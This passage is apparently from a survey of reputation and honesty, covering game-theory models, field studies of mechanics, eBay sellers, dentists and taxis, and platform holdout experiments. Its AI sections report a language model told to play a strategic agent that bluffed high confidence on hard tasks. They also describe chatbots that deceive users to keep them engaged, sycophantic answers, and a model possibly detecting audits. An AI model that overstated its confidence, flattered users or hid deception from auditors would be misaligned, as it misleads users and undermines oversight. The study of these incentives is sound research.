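In Ely and Välimäki's *Bad Reputation* (2003), only the mechanic can tell whether a car needs a tune-up or a new engine, and dishonest mechanics always replace the engine. An honest mechanic who wants future business therefore avoids replacing engines even when cars need it. Motorists who foresee this will not hire the mechanic. Because they learn about a mechanic only by hiring one, the mechanic then cannot win them back.

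### The Confidence Game

People who delegate work to AI agents also learn about an agent mainly by using it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who asks an agent how confident it is before deciding whether to delegate a task. The agent earns a fee whenever the user delegates, even if it then fails.

In the experiments, a completed task is worth 1 to the user. Doing it alone takes effort worth 0.5 and always works. Delegating it carries a fee of 0.1, and the agent succeeds on 85 percent of easy tasks and 15 percent of hard ones. Delegation is therefore worth 0.75 on average for an easy task and 0.05 for a hard one, compared with 0.5 for doing the work alone. The user wants to delegate only if the chance of success is at least 60 percent.

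The agent knows whether the task is easy or hard and reports either high or low confidence. The user does not know whether the agent is honest, meaning it always reports the truth, or strategic, meaning it maximizes its fees. The user also does not know whether the agent is more able, meaning 80 percent of its tasks are easy for it, or less able, meaning only 20 percent are. The user updates both beliefs after each report, and sees whether the agent succeeded only if they delegate the task.

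The game lasts two rounds, and a strategic agent maximizes

w × (fee in round 1) + (1 − w) × (fee in round 2)

where w is the weight on the present. A patient agent has a low w. The user considers only the payoff in the current round but carries their beliefs into the next one.

### Why honest reporting unravels

The second round is the last, so the agent has no reason to protect its reputation. If the user delegates only after a report of high confidence, every strategic agent reports high confidence. If the user won't delegate regardless of the report, the report has no effect.

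The user can't reasonably expect a strategic agent to report honestly in the first round, even though the agent has a reputation to preserve for the second. Suppose the user did expect this. They would take every high report to mean that the task was easy, and since agents fail on 15 percent of easy tasks, they would attribute a failure to bad luck rather than dishonesty. A strategic agent with a hard task could then report high confidence, collect the fee, and fail without losing any trust. It would therefore bluff, contrary to the user's expectation.

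The one-strike rule from the trust game would deter this bluff, because the agent would lose the second fee after any failure. Arghal and colleagues exclude this rule by assuming that, in the second round, the two sides don't play an equilibrium if another one would make both strictly better off. A user who still trusts the agent after a failure would lose by refusing its help, and so would the agent. Kivinen and Kuzmics used a similar idea to weaken threats in longer relationships.

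The impossibility of honesty therefore depends partly on this selection rule and partly on there being only two rounds. Arghal and colleagues argue that the second round can stand for the whole future, provided that the past affects behavior only through the user's beliefs about the agent. But users in a long relationship could follow other rules, such as leaving after a certain number of failures, and these can deter some lies.

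### How secure the reputation is

How much a strategic agent bluffs depends on how a failure would affect the user's trust. Suppose the user thinks the agent is equally likely to be able or less able, and expects strategic agents to bluff on every hard task.

If the user starts out 90 percent sure that the agent is honest, one failure after a high report lowers that to 57 percent, which is still enough for the user to delegate after a high report in the second round. Arghal and colleagues call this range of reputations the *robust* region. A strategic agent in this region bluffs on every hard task, however patient it is, because the user trusts it enough to keep delegating after a failure.

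If the user starts out 70 percent sure that the agent is honest, a failure lowers that belief to 26 percent, and the user stops delegating. This reputation is *fragile*, meaning that it survives a success but not a failure. A bluff earns the agent the first fee, but 85 percent of the time it fails and the agent loses the second fee. The agent therefore bluffs on every hard task if w > 0.85 × (1 − w), which means w above 0.46. A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time.

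The third region, *exposed*, is a thin strip with these values. It includes the case of a user who is 85 percent sure that the agent is honest but almost certain that it is less able. A less able agent should rarely have easy tasks, so a high report makes the user suspicious, and the user stops delegating even if the agent succeeds. In this region, the agent bluffs on every hard task if w is above 0.5.

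Once the agent values the future enough to limit its bluffing, making it more patient does not make it more honest. In the fragile example, a strategic agent bluffs on about 33 percent of hard tasks at any w below 0.46. At that rate, a failure leaves the user indifferent between delegating again and not, so they may or may not forgive it. As the agent becomes more patient, the user forgives more often, from 4 percent of failures at w = 0.45 to 94 percent at w = 0.05. This happens because an agent that cares a great deal about the second fee needs only a small chance of losing it to be indifferent between bluffing and telling the truth. If the user forgave less often, the agent would stop bluffing, the user would again read failures as bad luck, and bluffing would again go unpunished.

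A longer horizon can reduce bluffing when it takes the agent across the threshold, but it doesn't eliminate it. In the robust region, a longer horizon has no effect. Agents can also understate their confidence in some equilibria, but only if the user thinks most agents are strategic and treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one.

### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, play the agent. They told the model that it was able and strategic, explained that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth, and asked it to maximize its weighted fees. They also gave it the true chance of success on each task, so a false report couldn't come from ignorance. They collected 3,999 valid answers across 100 combinations of user beliefs and values of w.

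The model reported high confidence on 98 percent of the easy tasks and on 56 percent of the hard ones, where its information indicated that it would probably fail. It bluffed less than the theory predicts for a fully rational agent. Where such an agent would bluff on every hard task because it puts most weight on the present, the model bluffed on 72 percent. It also became more cautious when the second round mattered, even in the robust region, where caution gained it nothing.

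The model's own estimates help to explain this caution. Arghal and colleagues had asked it to estimate its earnings from each report. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance of delegation at 68 percent on average. In the robust region, where the second fee was guaranteed, it estimated that it would receive less than half of that fee. The model mostly chose the report that was best by its own estimates, so more accurate estimates of the user's trust would probably have led it to bluff more.

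A second test used real multiple-choice mathematics questions and didn't tell the model how likely it was to be right. When the researchers put the questions inside the game, the model's average stated confidence rose from 82 to 86 percent, while its accuracy fell from 73 to 67 percent. Among answers given with at least 90 percent confidence, 87 percent were right outside the game and 74 percent inside it. The researchers couldn't establish why accuracy fell, but the model's stated confidence also became a less reliable guide to which answers were right.

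Arghal and colleagues calculated the harm as a share of what a user would gain from an honest agent compared with doing every task alone. The bluffing they measured in the first test eliminated 68 percent of that gain for a user who took every report at face value. A user who knew how often the model bluffed could avoid only 29 percent of that loss, because they still could not tell which high reports were bluffs. They would lose about 48 percent of the possible gain.

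These figures come from combining the model's answers with an ideally rational simulated user, and they assume that strategic agents always bluff in the second round. They also vary with the wording of the prompt, with losses ranging from 68 to 85 percent across versions. A bigger limitation is that the researchers told the model to play a strategic agent. The test measures how one model plays that role, and doesn't establish whether training a model on fees would teach it to bluff.

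### Choosing between two answers

The cases so far involve one source and one audience. In RLHF, however, raters often compare two answers. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) shows that such a comparison can sustain honesty even if no one later reveals the truth.

Suppose the right answer is a number from 0 to 100, with every number equally likely. An expert knows the answer, and a second speaker, whom Hörner and Onuchic call the quack, knows nothing about it. A judge has their own estimate, which may be off by up to 25 points in either direction. The judge hears both speakers' answers and tries to pick the expert, while each speaker wants only to be picked.

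If the expert tells the truth, any answer more than 25 points from the judge's estimate must come from the quack. When only one answer is within 25 points, the judge picks that speaker. When both are, and the quack's guesses follow the same distribution as the true answers, the judge has no reason to prefer either. If the judge then tosses a coin, the quack does best by saying 50, which is within 25 points of the estimate half the time. An answer of 100 is within that range only a quarter of the time. The quack is therefore drawn toward the expected answer, as in the news model.

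The judge can remove it by favoring the less expected answer in a tie. In one version of the rule, the judge chooses the answer farther from 50 with a probability that rises from one half near the middle of the range to 83 percent at the ends. The quack then does equally well with any guess, so spreading guesses evenly over the range is a best response. The expert does best by telling the truth. The judge picks the expert 79 percent of the time, and Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other procedure does better, even a longer debate or a rule the judge commits to in advance.

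The judge loses nothing by favoring the unexpected answer, because they do it only when both speakers are equally likely to be the expert. Ottaviani and Sørensen's evaluator can't do this, because the expert's payoff in their model depends directly on the evaluator's belief, so two equally credible answers must earn the same reward. Hörner and Onuchic show that this brings back the incentive to give the expected answer.

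They apply the model to chatbot training, where the expert stands for a system that has the source or tool it needs and the quack for one that lacks it. Only the second system gives false answers. In extensions of the model, its guesses can still lean toward what the rater expects, especially if it already has a good reputation. If the rater starts out 60 percent sure that one system is the expert, and that system is actually the quack, it guesses only within the middle two-thirds of the range. At 80 percent, it stays within the middle quarter, where its guesses are more likely to look plausible.

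The result requires raters to know something about the answer and to break ties in an unusual way. The preference for agreement that produces sycophancy has the opposite effect, because raters who choose the familiar answer in a tie encourage agreement even more than raters who choose at random. The game also has equilibria in which both speakers' answers are meaningless, so comparing answers can train honesty but is not guaranteed to.

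### Deception that users allow for

Users may keep talking to a system even if they know how often it deceives them. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) analyzes emotional support chatbots that earn more when users continue a conversation. A user either needs support or is fine, but only the chatbot knows which. The user continues only if they think the probability that they need support is above some threshold. During training, the developer decides how often the chatbot will tell each kind of user that they need support.

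Suppose 30 percent of users need support, and users keep talking to a chatbot only if they think there is at least a 50 percent chance that they need support. An honest chatbot would keep 30 percent of users talking. The most profitable chatbot tells everyone who needs support that they do, and tells the same thing to about 43 percent of the users who don't. Half of the users who hear this message need support, which is just enough for all of them to continue, so the chatbot keeps 60 percent of users talking.

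The chatbot lies less to skeptical users. If users continue only when they see at least a 75 percent chance that they are not fine, it can lie to at most 14 percent of those who are fine. Users' self-knowledge has a similar effect. If the threshold stays at its original level but users judge their own condition correctly three times in four, the chatbot can again lie to at most 14 percent of those who are fine if it wants to convince even the users who feel fine.

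Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the deception doesn't make users worse off, but their baseline is a user who receives no information. In the example, a user's expected payoff is 0.35 with either no information or the deceptive chatbot, and would be 0.5 with an honest one. The deceptive chatbot makes its messages just reliable enough for users to act on, so users gain nothing from them.

The model covers a single decision, so users have no later interaction in which to react to a lie. Pahuja and colleagues note that trust may erode over time if users discover systematic deception, but users in the model already know the overall rate of lying and continue anyway. The solution has the same form as the health agency's best rate of false warnings in Mathevet and colleagues' model, except that there the public learned the truth after every warning. A user who is told that they need support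 may never find out whether that was true.

### Which assumptions change the result

These models reach different conclusions mainly because they differ in what the adviser gains from and what the other side can learn.

| Model | What the adviser gains from | What the other side learns besides the message | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentzkow and Shapiro | Readers' belief in its quality | The truth, some of the time | Honesty if the truth comes out often enough |
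| Ottaviani and Sørensen | The evaluator's belief in its expertise | The truth, always | Honesty only in special cases, such as two fairly evenly matched outcomes |
| Arghal and colleagues | Fees from delegated tasks | Success or failure, only after delegating | Some bluffing, however patient the agent |
| Hörner and Onuchic | The judge's choice between two speakers | A rough estimate of the answer | An honest expert, if the judge favors unexpected answers in ties |
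| Pahuja and colleagues | Continued conversation | Nothing, or the user's own sense of how they feel | As much lying as users will tolerate |

Learning an outcome helps only if it distinguishes a lie from an honest mistake. In the Confidence Game, a failed task could mean either. Suppose a user starts out 90 percent sure that the agent is honest and thinks it equally likely to be able or less able. If the user could see afterwards whether the task had been hard for the agent, they would recognize a bluff immediately and stop delegating. An agent that valued the second fee more than the first would then report honestly in the first round. Without that information, the same agent bluffs on every hard task. The standard reputation models give better results for honesty partly because they assume that people can learn about conduct, at least statistically, from what they observe.

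The other important difference is whether the adviser is rewarded for honest answers or merely for welcome ones. Caring more about the future strengthens whichever incentive the audience's beliefs create. In Morris's model, a sincere adviser gives worse advice because later influence matters, and the mechanic's wish for future business drives customers away. Long-term rewards can have the same effect on a chatbot if users stay with the one that seems wisest to them and cannot check its answers.

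A single chatbot also answers both questions that users can check, such as those about code or arithmetic, and questions on which they rarely learn the truth, such as those about their relationships or business plans. Users may reasonably become more confident in the chatbot when the answers they check turn out to be right, and they may then extend that confidence to its other answers. A system that maximizes long-term use could therefore do best by being accurate on the questions that users check and agreeable on the rest, and its record of accuracy would make its flattery more convincing.

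## Field studies of sellers who depend on repeat custom

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge their quality, and a chatbot's answers differ in the same way. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished *search goods*, which buyers can judge before they pay, such as a coat they try on, from *experience goods*, which they can judge only after use, such as a restaurant meal. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added *credence goods*, whose quality the buyer can't judge even afterwards. A driver can tell that a repaired car runs, but not whether it needed the new part.

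A seller gains little by lying about a search good, because the buyer can look for themselves. A lie about an experience good may work once, but the wish for later sales can deter it, because the chance of detection (q in the break-even inequality) is high. For a credence good, q is close to zero and a cheated buyer may come back satisfied, so that wish should deter lying much less. Researchers have tested both predictions on real sellers.

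### Postcards on eBay

On the auction site eBay, buyers usually pay before the seller ships, and can then compare what arrives with its description. In the early 2000s, buyers and sellers could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative after a sale. Every listing showed the seller's score, which was the number of people who had rated them positively minus the number who had rated them negatively.

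In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) ran a randomized experiment with a postcard dealer who had a feedback score above 2,000 and only one negative rating. The dealer listed matched pairs of lots of vintage postcards, randomly assigning one lot in each pair to his established identity and the other to one of seven new identities. Buyers got the same service either way. Across 198 pairs, the established identity sold 63 percent of its lots and the new ones 56 percent. The researchers estimated that buyers would pay the established identity 8.1 percent more than the new ones.

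The dealer's established identity earned a premium of about $1.20, or 8 percent, on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −1 to 19 percent. Some of the premium may come from people who already knew the dealer. Counting each bidder once per lot, his past customers made up at least 24 percent of the bidders for the established identity and 11 percent for the new ones.

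Even a small premium gives a dealer something to lose. A dealer who keeps one buyer's payment, ships nothing and starts again under a new name gains roughly the price of one lot, but then earns about 8 percent less on each later one. After 13 similar sales, he has lost more than he stole. The lower prices would probably last longer than that, because the new identities' first dozen or so positive ratings did not measurably narrow the gap. But the experiment did not measure how many buyers the dealer could cheat before he had to give up the old name.

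Bad reviews of new sellers had no measurable effect. Using fictitious accounts, the researchers bought lots from three of the new identities and gave each identity one or two negative ratings, complaining that the goods didn't match the description or were in worse condition. In 35 further matched pairs of lots, the identities with negative ratings sold 14 and those without sold 16, and prices did not differ significantly.

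Buyers had good reason to care about such ratings. In earlier eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no others received a neutral or negative rating on 0.7 percent of their next sales, compared with 2.5 percent for sellers who already had exactly one neutral or negative rating. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score, which one complaint barely changes. The sample was also small, and buyers may have doubted complaints from accounts with no history.

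Established sellers seem to have more to lose from a bad rating. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers and found that sales grew by 5 percent a week before a seller's first negative rating and shrank by 8 percent a week after it. At that rate, a seller loses a third of weekly sales in five weeks. Later negative ratings arrived 25 percent faster and had much less effect. These ratings were not random, so some sellers may have lost sales for the same reason they got the bad rating, such as neglecting the business.

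The way eBay displayed ratings may explain part of the difference between the two studies. In 2003, after the postcard experiment, eBay began to show the percentage of positive ratings next to the score. Buyers previously had to click through to find this information. According to Resnick and colleagues, an earlier version of Cabral and Hortacsu's paper found that the share of negative ratings affected prices only after this change.

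Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and that sellers received more negative ratings than usual just before leaving. Bad ratings may drive sellers out, but a seller who has already decided to leave also has little reason to treat the last few buyers well, like the adviser in the last round of the trust game.

### How sellers improve their ratings

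Ratings can also overstate how well sellers treat people, a problem known as rating inflation. About half of eBay's buyers left no rating, and nobody knows how many of them were unhappy. Sellers received a negative rating only 1 percent of the time. Good service may explain much of this, but Resnick and colleagues compare a positive rating to a polite thank-you. Buyers and sellers rated each other, so a buyer who also sold things had a further reason to be generous, in the hope of a positive rating in return.

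Sellers could also raise their scores by making purchases and collecting favorable ratings for them, because eBay added the ratings that people earned as buyers to those they earned as sellers. In the earlier version of their paper, Cabral and Hortacsu (2004) describe this as a way to "buy" a reputation. In their model, better sellers gain more from doing this, so a purchased reputation isn't necessarily misleading. Sellers with bad records are more likely to leave, and may return under a new identity.

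The postcard experiment shows how easily someone can plant fake reviews. eBay accepted ratings only after a completed auction, so the researchers had to buy the lots, but a typical lot cost only about $15. A competitor could have planted the same complaints, and a seller could have used a second account to leave praise.

### Garages that expect the customer back

Car repair is a test of the prediction for credence goods. Iowa State University's *The economics of the automotive repair trade* offers the hopeful view that drivers who return to a garage often enough may eventually suspect that it recommends too much work. In a field experiment published in 2012, the economist Henry Schneider tested whether the prospect of repeat business makes mechanics more honest.

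Schneider loosened the battery cable of a used Subaru and drained some of its coolant before each visit to a garage. He told the mechanics that the car sometimes failed to start and asked for a thorough inspection. The blog post *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012) gives the results for 40 garages. Only 27 told him about the loose cable, and only 11 about the low coolant, which can ruin an engine. Ten recommended expensive repairs that the car clearly didn't need, such as a new starter motor.

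The 29 garages that didn't mention the coolant were more likely careless than fraudulent, since they gave up an easy sale. An ordinary driver couldn't have told the difference, and might not have discovered either problem until the engine overheated.

Schneider varied the prospect of repeat business by telling some mechanics that he was new in town and looking for a reliable garage, and others that he was leaving town. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, report that this had no detectable effect on which repairs the mechanics made or what they charged for them. Only the diagnosis fee differed. It was about 37 percent lower when the mechanics expected repeat business. Schneider's explanation is that customers can see the fee more easily than they can judge the repair.

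An experiment of this size could have missed a modest improvement in honesty, and a remark about moving to town is a weak substitute for years of repeat business. Rasch and Waibel found some evidence on the other side. They studied undercover visits by the German Automobile Association and found that garages with little concern for their reputation overcharged more often. Those garages may also have differed from the others in ways the study didn't measure.

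Repeat custom can also reward sellers for telling customers what they want to hear. In California's vehicle emissions tests, an inspector can fail a car to sell a repair. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard 2001) found that drivers were 30 percent more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. This discourages inspectors from failing clean cars, but it also gives them a reason to pass dirty ones. Drivers are pleased to pass whether or not the result is correct, much as a chatbot's user may be pleased to hear that their business plan is sound even if it isn't.

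### Dentists and taxi drivers

Making a check more likely can also deter a dishonest expert. In a Swiss experiment that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, one patient whose teeth needed no treatment visited 180 dentists, and 50 of them (28 percent) recommended treatment. The researchers counted all 50 recommendations as fraud, though some dentists may have sincerely misjudged the case.

The patient told some of the dentists that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where other dentists give free advice, and was waiting for an answer. Of these dentists, 27 percent recommended needless treatment, compared with 29 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A conflicting second opinion might have led the patient to leave the dentist, but it might also have seemed like an ordinary professional disagreement.

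Taxi drivers in Athens responded to what their passengers seemed to know. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017) describes an experiment with 348 undercover rides. Three passengers took separate taxis for the same trip at nearly the same time. One spoke Greek and only named the destination, another spoke Greek but said he didn't know the city, and the third said the same in English. GPS loggers recorded the routes so that the researchers could calculate the correct fare.

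Drivers took Greek visitors and foreigners on longer detours than local passengers. Fares are regulated nationally, so a Greek visitor would probably know the rules, but a foreigner might not. Drivers overcharged foreigners on 23 percent of rides and Greek speakers on 6 percent. Overcharging raised the price of a trip by about 25 percent.

Athens has about 14,000 taxi drivers, so none of them could expect to see the same passenger again. They also kept any overcharge. Even so, they charged foreigners correctly on 77 percent of rides, which a purely selfish driver would have had little reason to do. People have motives for honesty besides future business, such as conscience or habit, so repeat custom may not be why most merchants are honest. An AI system trained only on users' reactions might not have those other motives.

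### Reputation in laboratory markets

Dulleck and colleagues (2011), in another paper titled *The Economics of Credence Goods*, created an experimental market with 936 participants in which they knew exactly what every customer needed. In some versions, customers could track how each seller had treated them. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that this increased trade and reduced overcharging, but only in markets that had neither liability, which prevented sellers from providing too little treatment, nor a way for customers to verify which treatment they had received.

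Letting customers choose among sellers lowered prices but didn't prevent inadequate treatment. Without either protection, the rate of such treatment rose from 53 to 73 percent. In a later experiment by other researchers, sellers cheated more when they competed on price than when prices were fixed. When sellers competed on price, customers were more willing to return to one who had treated them badly, and low prices left sellers less profit to lose by damaging their reputations, as in Klein and Leffler's model.

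Another laboratory study tested whether reputation causes the harm predicted by Ely and Välimäki's model of the honest mechanic. It found hardly any sign of that harm, and the benefits of reputation were also generally smaller than theory predicted. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer conclude from the laboratory and field studies together that reputation has no particularly systematic effect on fraud in credence goods markets. Online ratings might do better by directing customers to honest experts, but *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* reports that few researchers have measured whether they do.

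### From mechanics to AI advice

Much of the advice people seek from AI systems is a credence good, unlike working code, which is an experience good. Someone who settles a lawsuit on an AI's advice never learns what would have happened in court. For questions like this, the field studies give little reason to expect that a longer relationship alone will produce honesty. As with the garages' lower diagnosis fee, training a model on months of use may improve what users notice, such as speed or friendliness, without changing the quality of the advice.

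But an AI provider is much more exposed than a garage, because proof that its model deceives people can cost it sales everywhere at once. Such proof is also easier to get. Although the Swiss researchers learned a good deal about dentists in general, they learned very little about any one dentist, because each saw the patient only once. By contrast, 180 test conversations with an AI system would all give evidence about the same adviser. If it made needless recommendations as often as the dentists did, about 50 of the conversations would contain one.

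The testers would recognize these recommendations because they had written the cases themselves, just as Schneider knew what was wrong with his car. An auditor can therefore easily check some answers that are credence goods for the user, and can detect deception that no user could discover alone.

Auditors would still have to vary who seems to be asking, because a single model can give different answers to different people and might treat users who sound uninformed as the Athens drivers treated foreigners. The model might also detect that it is being tested, whereas the mechanics had no reason to suspect Schneider. Even if an audit found dishonesty, the model's behavior would change only if the provider then retrained or replaced it.

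## Long-running experiments on engagement-ranked media

The studies of sellers mostly covered short dealings, often a single sale. Online platforms can observe the same customers for years and experiment on them. A platform can show a random group of users more clickbait or worse search results, leave everyone else on the usual version, and compare how much the two groups use it months later. Several companies have done this, and some of their results are public.

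### How a feed chooses what to show

A video homepage or social media feed can show only a few of the available items. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with participants from seven platforms to describe how platforms choose which items to show. For each item, statistical models predict how likely the user is to click, comment, share and so on. The platform multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds the results, and shows the items with the highest totals first.

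Suppose a click has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10. A post with a 10 percent chance of a click and a 3 percent chance of a comment scores 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. It ranks above a post with a 20 percent chance of a click and a 1 percent chance of a comment, which scores 0.3.

Real formulas often have hundreds more terms. Some are quality scores, which rate the item itself rather than one user's likely reaction to it. A platform might use them to demote posts that its software classifies as spam, or to promote sources that paid raters consider reliable.

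The predictions in the formula cover only a user's immediate reaction to each item. Only the company's staff look at longer periods. They test a proposed change for a week or two, judge teams on their results over six to twelve months, and track retention and revenue for the whole company. A slow loss of users therefore affects the ranking only if someone notices it and adjusts the formula. Platforms want to find the weights that maximize retention, but Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to do so. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, and records of ordinary use are misleading. For example, people with more free time may both click more and stay longer, whatever the feed shows them.

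### Short tests and long holdouts

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. It reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 randomized tests a year. Most tests last two weeks or less, although the companies set their business goals by the quarter or the year. The experts' typical example is a company that has seven days of data on clicks, comments and return visits, and wants to know how a new ranking formula will affect the number of daily users six months later.

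Waiting six months for results means that engineers have to maintain two versions of the product and one group of users goes without the better version. The same experts note that chatbot developers may face a similar problem when they change a model or its standing instructions. For instance, OpenAI's short tests of a GPT-4o update looked favorable even though the update was sycophantic.

In a *holdout experiment*, a company keeps a random group of users on a different version for months or years. Because users are assigned at random, a lasting difference between large groups must come from the product. This avoids the credit-assignment problem, because the company doesn't need to know which post or answer drove anyone away. However, each holdout yields only one comparison between two versions, so it can help staff choose between them but provides little data for training a model.

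Long holdouts can also be hard to interpret, because companies keep changing their products while the experiment runs. Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe two ways to separate what users have learned from differences in the product itself. One is to give both groups the same version at the end, so that any remaining difference must come from their earlier experience.

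The other solution gives results while the experiment is still running. Each day, the researchers show the new version to a fresh random sample of people who normally see the old one. Both this sample and the long-term group see the same version that day, but only the long-term group has had months to get used to it. The difference in behavior between the two groups shows how far users' behavior has changed.

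### Results that changed direction

Facebook gave a random group of users a feed ranked with fewer quality terms. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the most important terms removed were filters against clickbait and against "ad farms," websites that exist mainly to show advertisements. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active. A company relying on a one-month test might have removed the filters for everyone.

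The experiment supports the long-horizon argument well, because clickbait is a form of deception and the users who saw more of it eventually used Facebook less. Its main weakness is that Facebook switched off several filters together, so we can't tell how much of the later decline came from clickbait. Cunningham and colleagues also give no figure for that decline.

YouTube got a similar result sooner when it demoted videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group that still saw such videos at their old rank. In its own account of its recommendation system, YouTube reports that demoting these videos raised watch time by 0.5 percent over two and a half months.

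Facebook also tried sending people only the notifications it judged relevant. Sigerson and colleagues report that time spent on Facebook fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year. This may be because people pay more attention to notifications when most of them are worth opening. Meta says in *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) that it sent fewer notifications and raised the rate at which people engaged with them. That is weaker evidence, because a company can raise the average rate simply by dropping the notifications people were least likely to open.

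### Worse search results on purpose

In early 2011, Microsoft deliberately made its search engine Bing worse for some users. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes the experiment, which lasted 47 days and involved 2.2 million people. Half of them got results from an older, less sophisticated ranking program. When they searched for "yahoo email," for instance, the page they probably wanted no longer came first.

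For about three days, users with the worse results started slightly more search sessions than the others. Then their use declined, and it took almost two weeks for the accumulated difference in sessions to become statistically significant. They also entered about 2 percent more distinct queries per session on the first day, because they had to rephrase their searches. A company that counted queries as success would have concluded that the older program was better.

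Users with the worse results searched on only 0.3 percent fewer days overall, and the time between their first and last searches was no shorter, so there was no sign that more of them had abandoned Bing. This average understates the effect of bad results, because many common searches still produced the same top results. Song and colleagues looked separately at about 5,000 people who had three normal weeks and then made one of roughly 450 searches for which the old program did especially badly. Compared with similar users who got good results, these people's daily sessions fell by about 5 percent in the first few days and by as much as 20 percent later.

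Many of them kept using Bing, but for easier searches. Before the bad results, about 42 percent of their searches were for a particular website, such as Facebook. Afterwards, about 52 percent were. They clicked on results less often during the first week. Their click rate then returned nearly to normal as they turned to these simpler searches, even though they trusted Bing less with harder ones.

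Bing's users could see immediately that a result was useless, yet the average loss over 47 days was only a fraction of a percent. A deception that users rarely notice would presumably cause a smaller loss.

### From clicks to watch time

YouTube's decision to stop ranking videos by clicks is probably the best-known case of a platform lengthening its horizon. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* reports that the company had trained its recommendation software to maximize clicks, and uploaders had responded with misleading titles and images. Someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. If that person then tried four more videos, the software counted all five clicks as successes.

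On March 15, 2012, YouTube began ranking videos mainly by how long people watched them. Views fell by about 20 percent in one day, while the number of visitors held steady and watch time rose. One uploader had quit his job to make videos that YouTube's engineering director considered misleading. He complained to the director that he could no longer pay his mortgage.

YouTube changed the ranking for everyone at once, without a holdout group, so other events may explain part of the later growth in watch time. Cunningham and colleagues say the change increased long-term retention, but YouTube's own account includes no retention figure.

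Watch time, the new measure, gave low scores to videos that lost their viewers quickly, but a false video that held people's attention for twenty minutes scored well. YouTube later found that even watch time was a poor guide to what people valued, since they sometimes regretted the time they had spent watching. It began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, trained a model to predict the ratings of those who didn't answer, and counted only the time spent on videos rated four or five.

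### Harm that users learn slowly

Poor content can also make users less likely to engage with other content of the same kind. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Google researchers Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found that people who had seen poor ads on Google's search pages became less likely to click on any ads there, which they call ads blindness. Good ads made people more likely to click. The effect depended on the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, including the quality of the pages they linked to.

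An advertiser whose ad promises more than its page delivers gains the extra clicks, but all advertisers share the loss of trust. Google earns money from all of them, so it has more reason than any single advertiser to prevent this. In 2011 it changed its ad auction to give more weight to how satisfied people were after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

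They also built a model that predicts these long-run changes from ad quality, so that Google could account for them without running a long study each time. The model had very little training data, because each data point required a study that usually lasted about three months. It worked for a fairly wide range of changes to the ad system, but the effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict.

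*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a longer experiment, which the internet radio service Pandora ran for 21 months on almost 35 million listeners. Pandora assigned some of them to nine groups, with three, four or six commercial breaks an hour and an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. It didn't always have a suitable ad to play, but the group with the most ads still heard more than twice as many as the group with the fewest.

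Listeners who heard more ads listened to Pandora for fewer hours and on fewer days, and were less likely to be listening at all in the final month. The effect was three times as large as a month-long test would have shown, though its direction was the same throughout. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports that in a later experiment with more than seven million Pandora users, the effect on listening took over a year to stabilize.

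Users notice an advertisement well within a year, so the delay must have other causes, such as the time it takes to judge whether the number of ads has really changed, or to break a habit. The same may be true of deception, so the T in the inequality should include the time users take to change their behavior as well as the time they take to discover a lie.

The experiment also shows how a company can profit from annoying its users. Listeners who heard more ads were more likely to buy Pandora's ad-free subscription. A system rewarded for subscriptions would have learned that annoying users of the free service increased its reward, even though it reduced their listening.

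### How often results reverse

Most of the experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop expected the size of an effect to change over time, but usually not its direction. At Pinterest, for example, adding a badge to attract users' attention raised the number of daily users by 7 percent at first and by 2.5 percent in the long run. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a company would see only about 15 percent of it after a week and 28 percent after two weeks.

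Microsoft looked for experiments in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none. Bing's experiment with deliberately worsened results is consistent with this, because the early rise in sessions was too small to be significant.

The most detailed evidence comes from Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, asked whether two weeks of data would have led the company to the same conclusions as two months. They used a *surrogate index*, a short-run stand-in for a long-run outcome:

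predicted 63-day average = b₀ + b₁·Y₁ + b₂·Y₂ + … + b₁₄·Y₁₄

Here Y₁ to Y₁₄ are a member's values for the first 14 days of the test on the measure Netflix wanted to predict, such as daily use. The researchers estimated the weights b from other data that already covered all 63 days.

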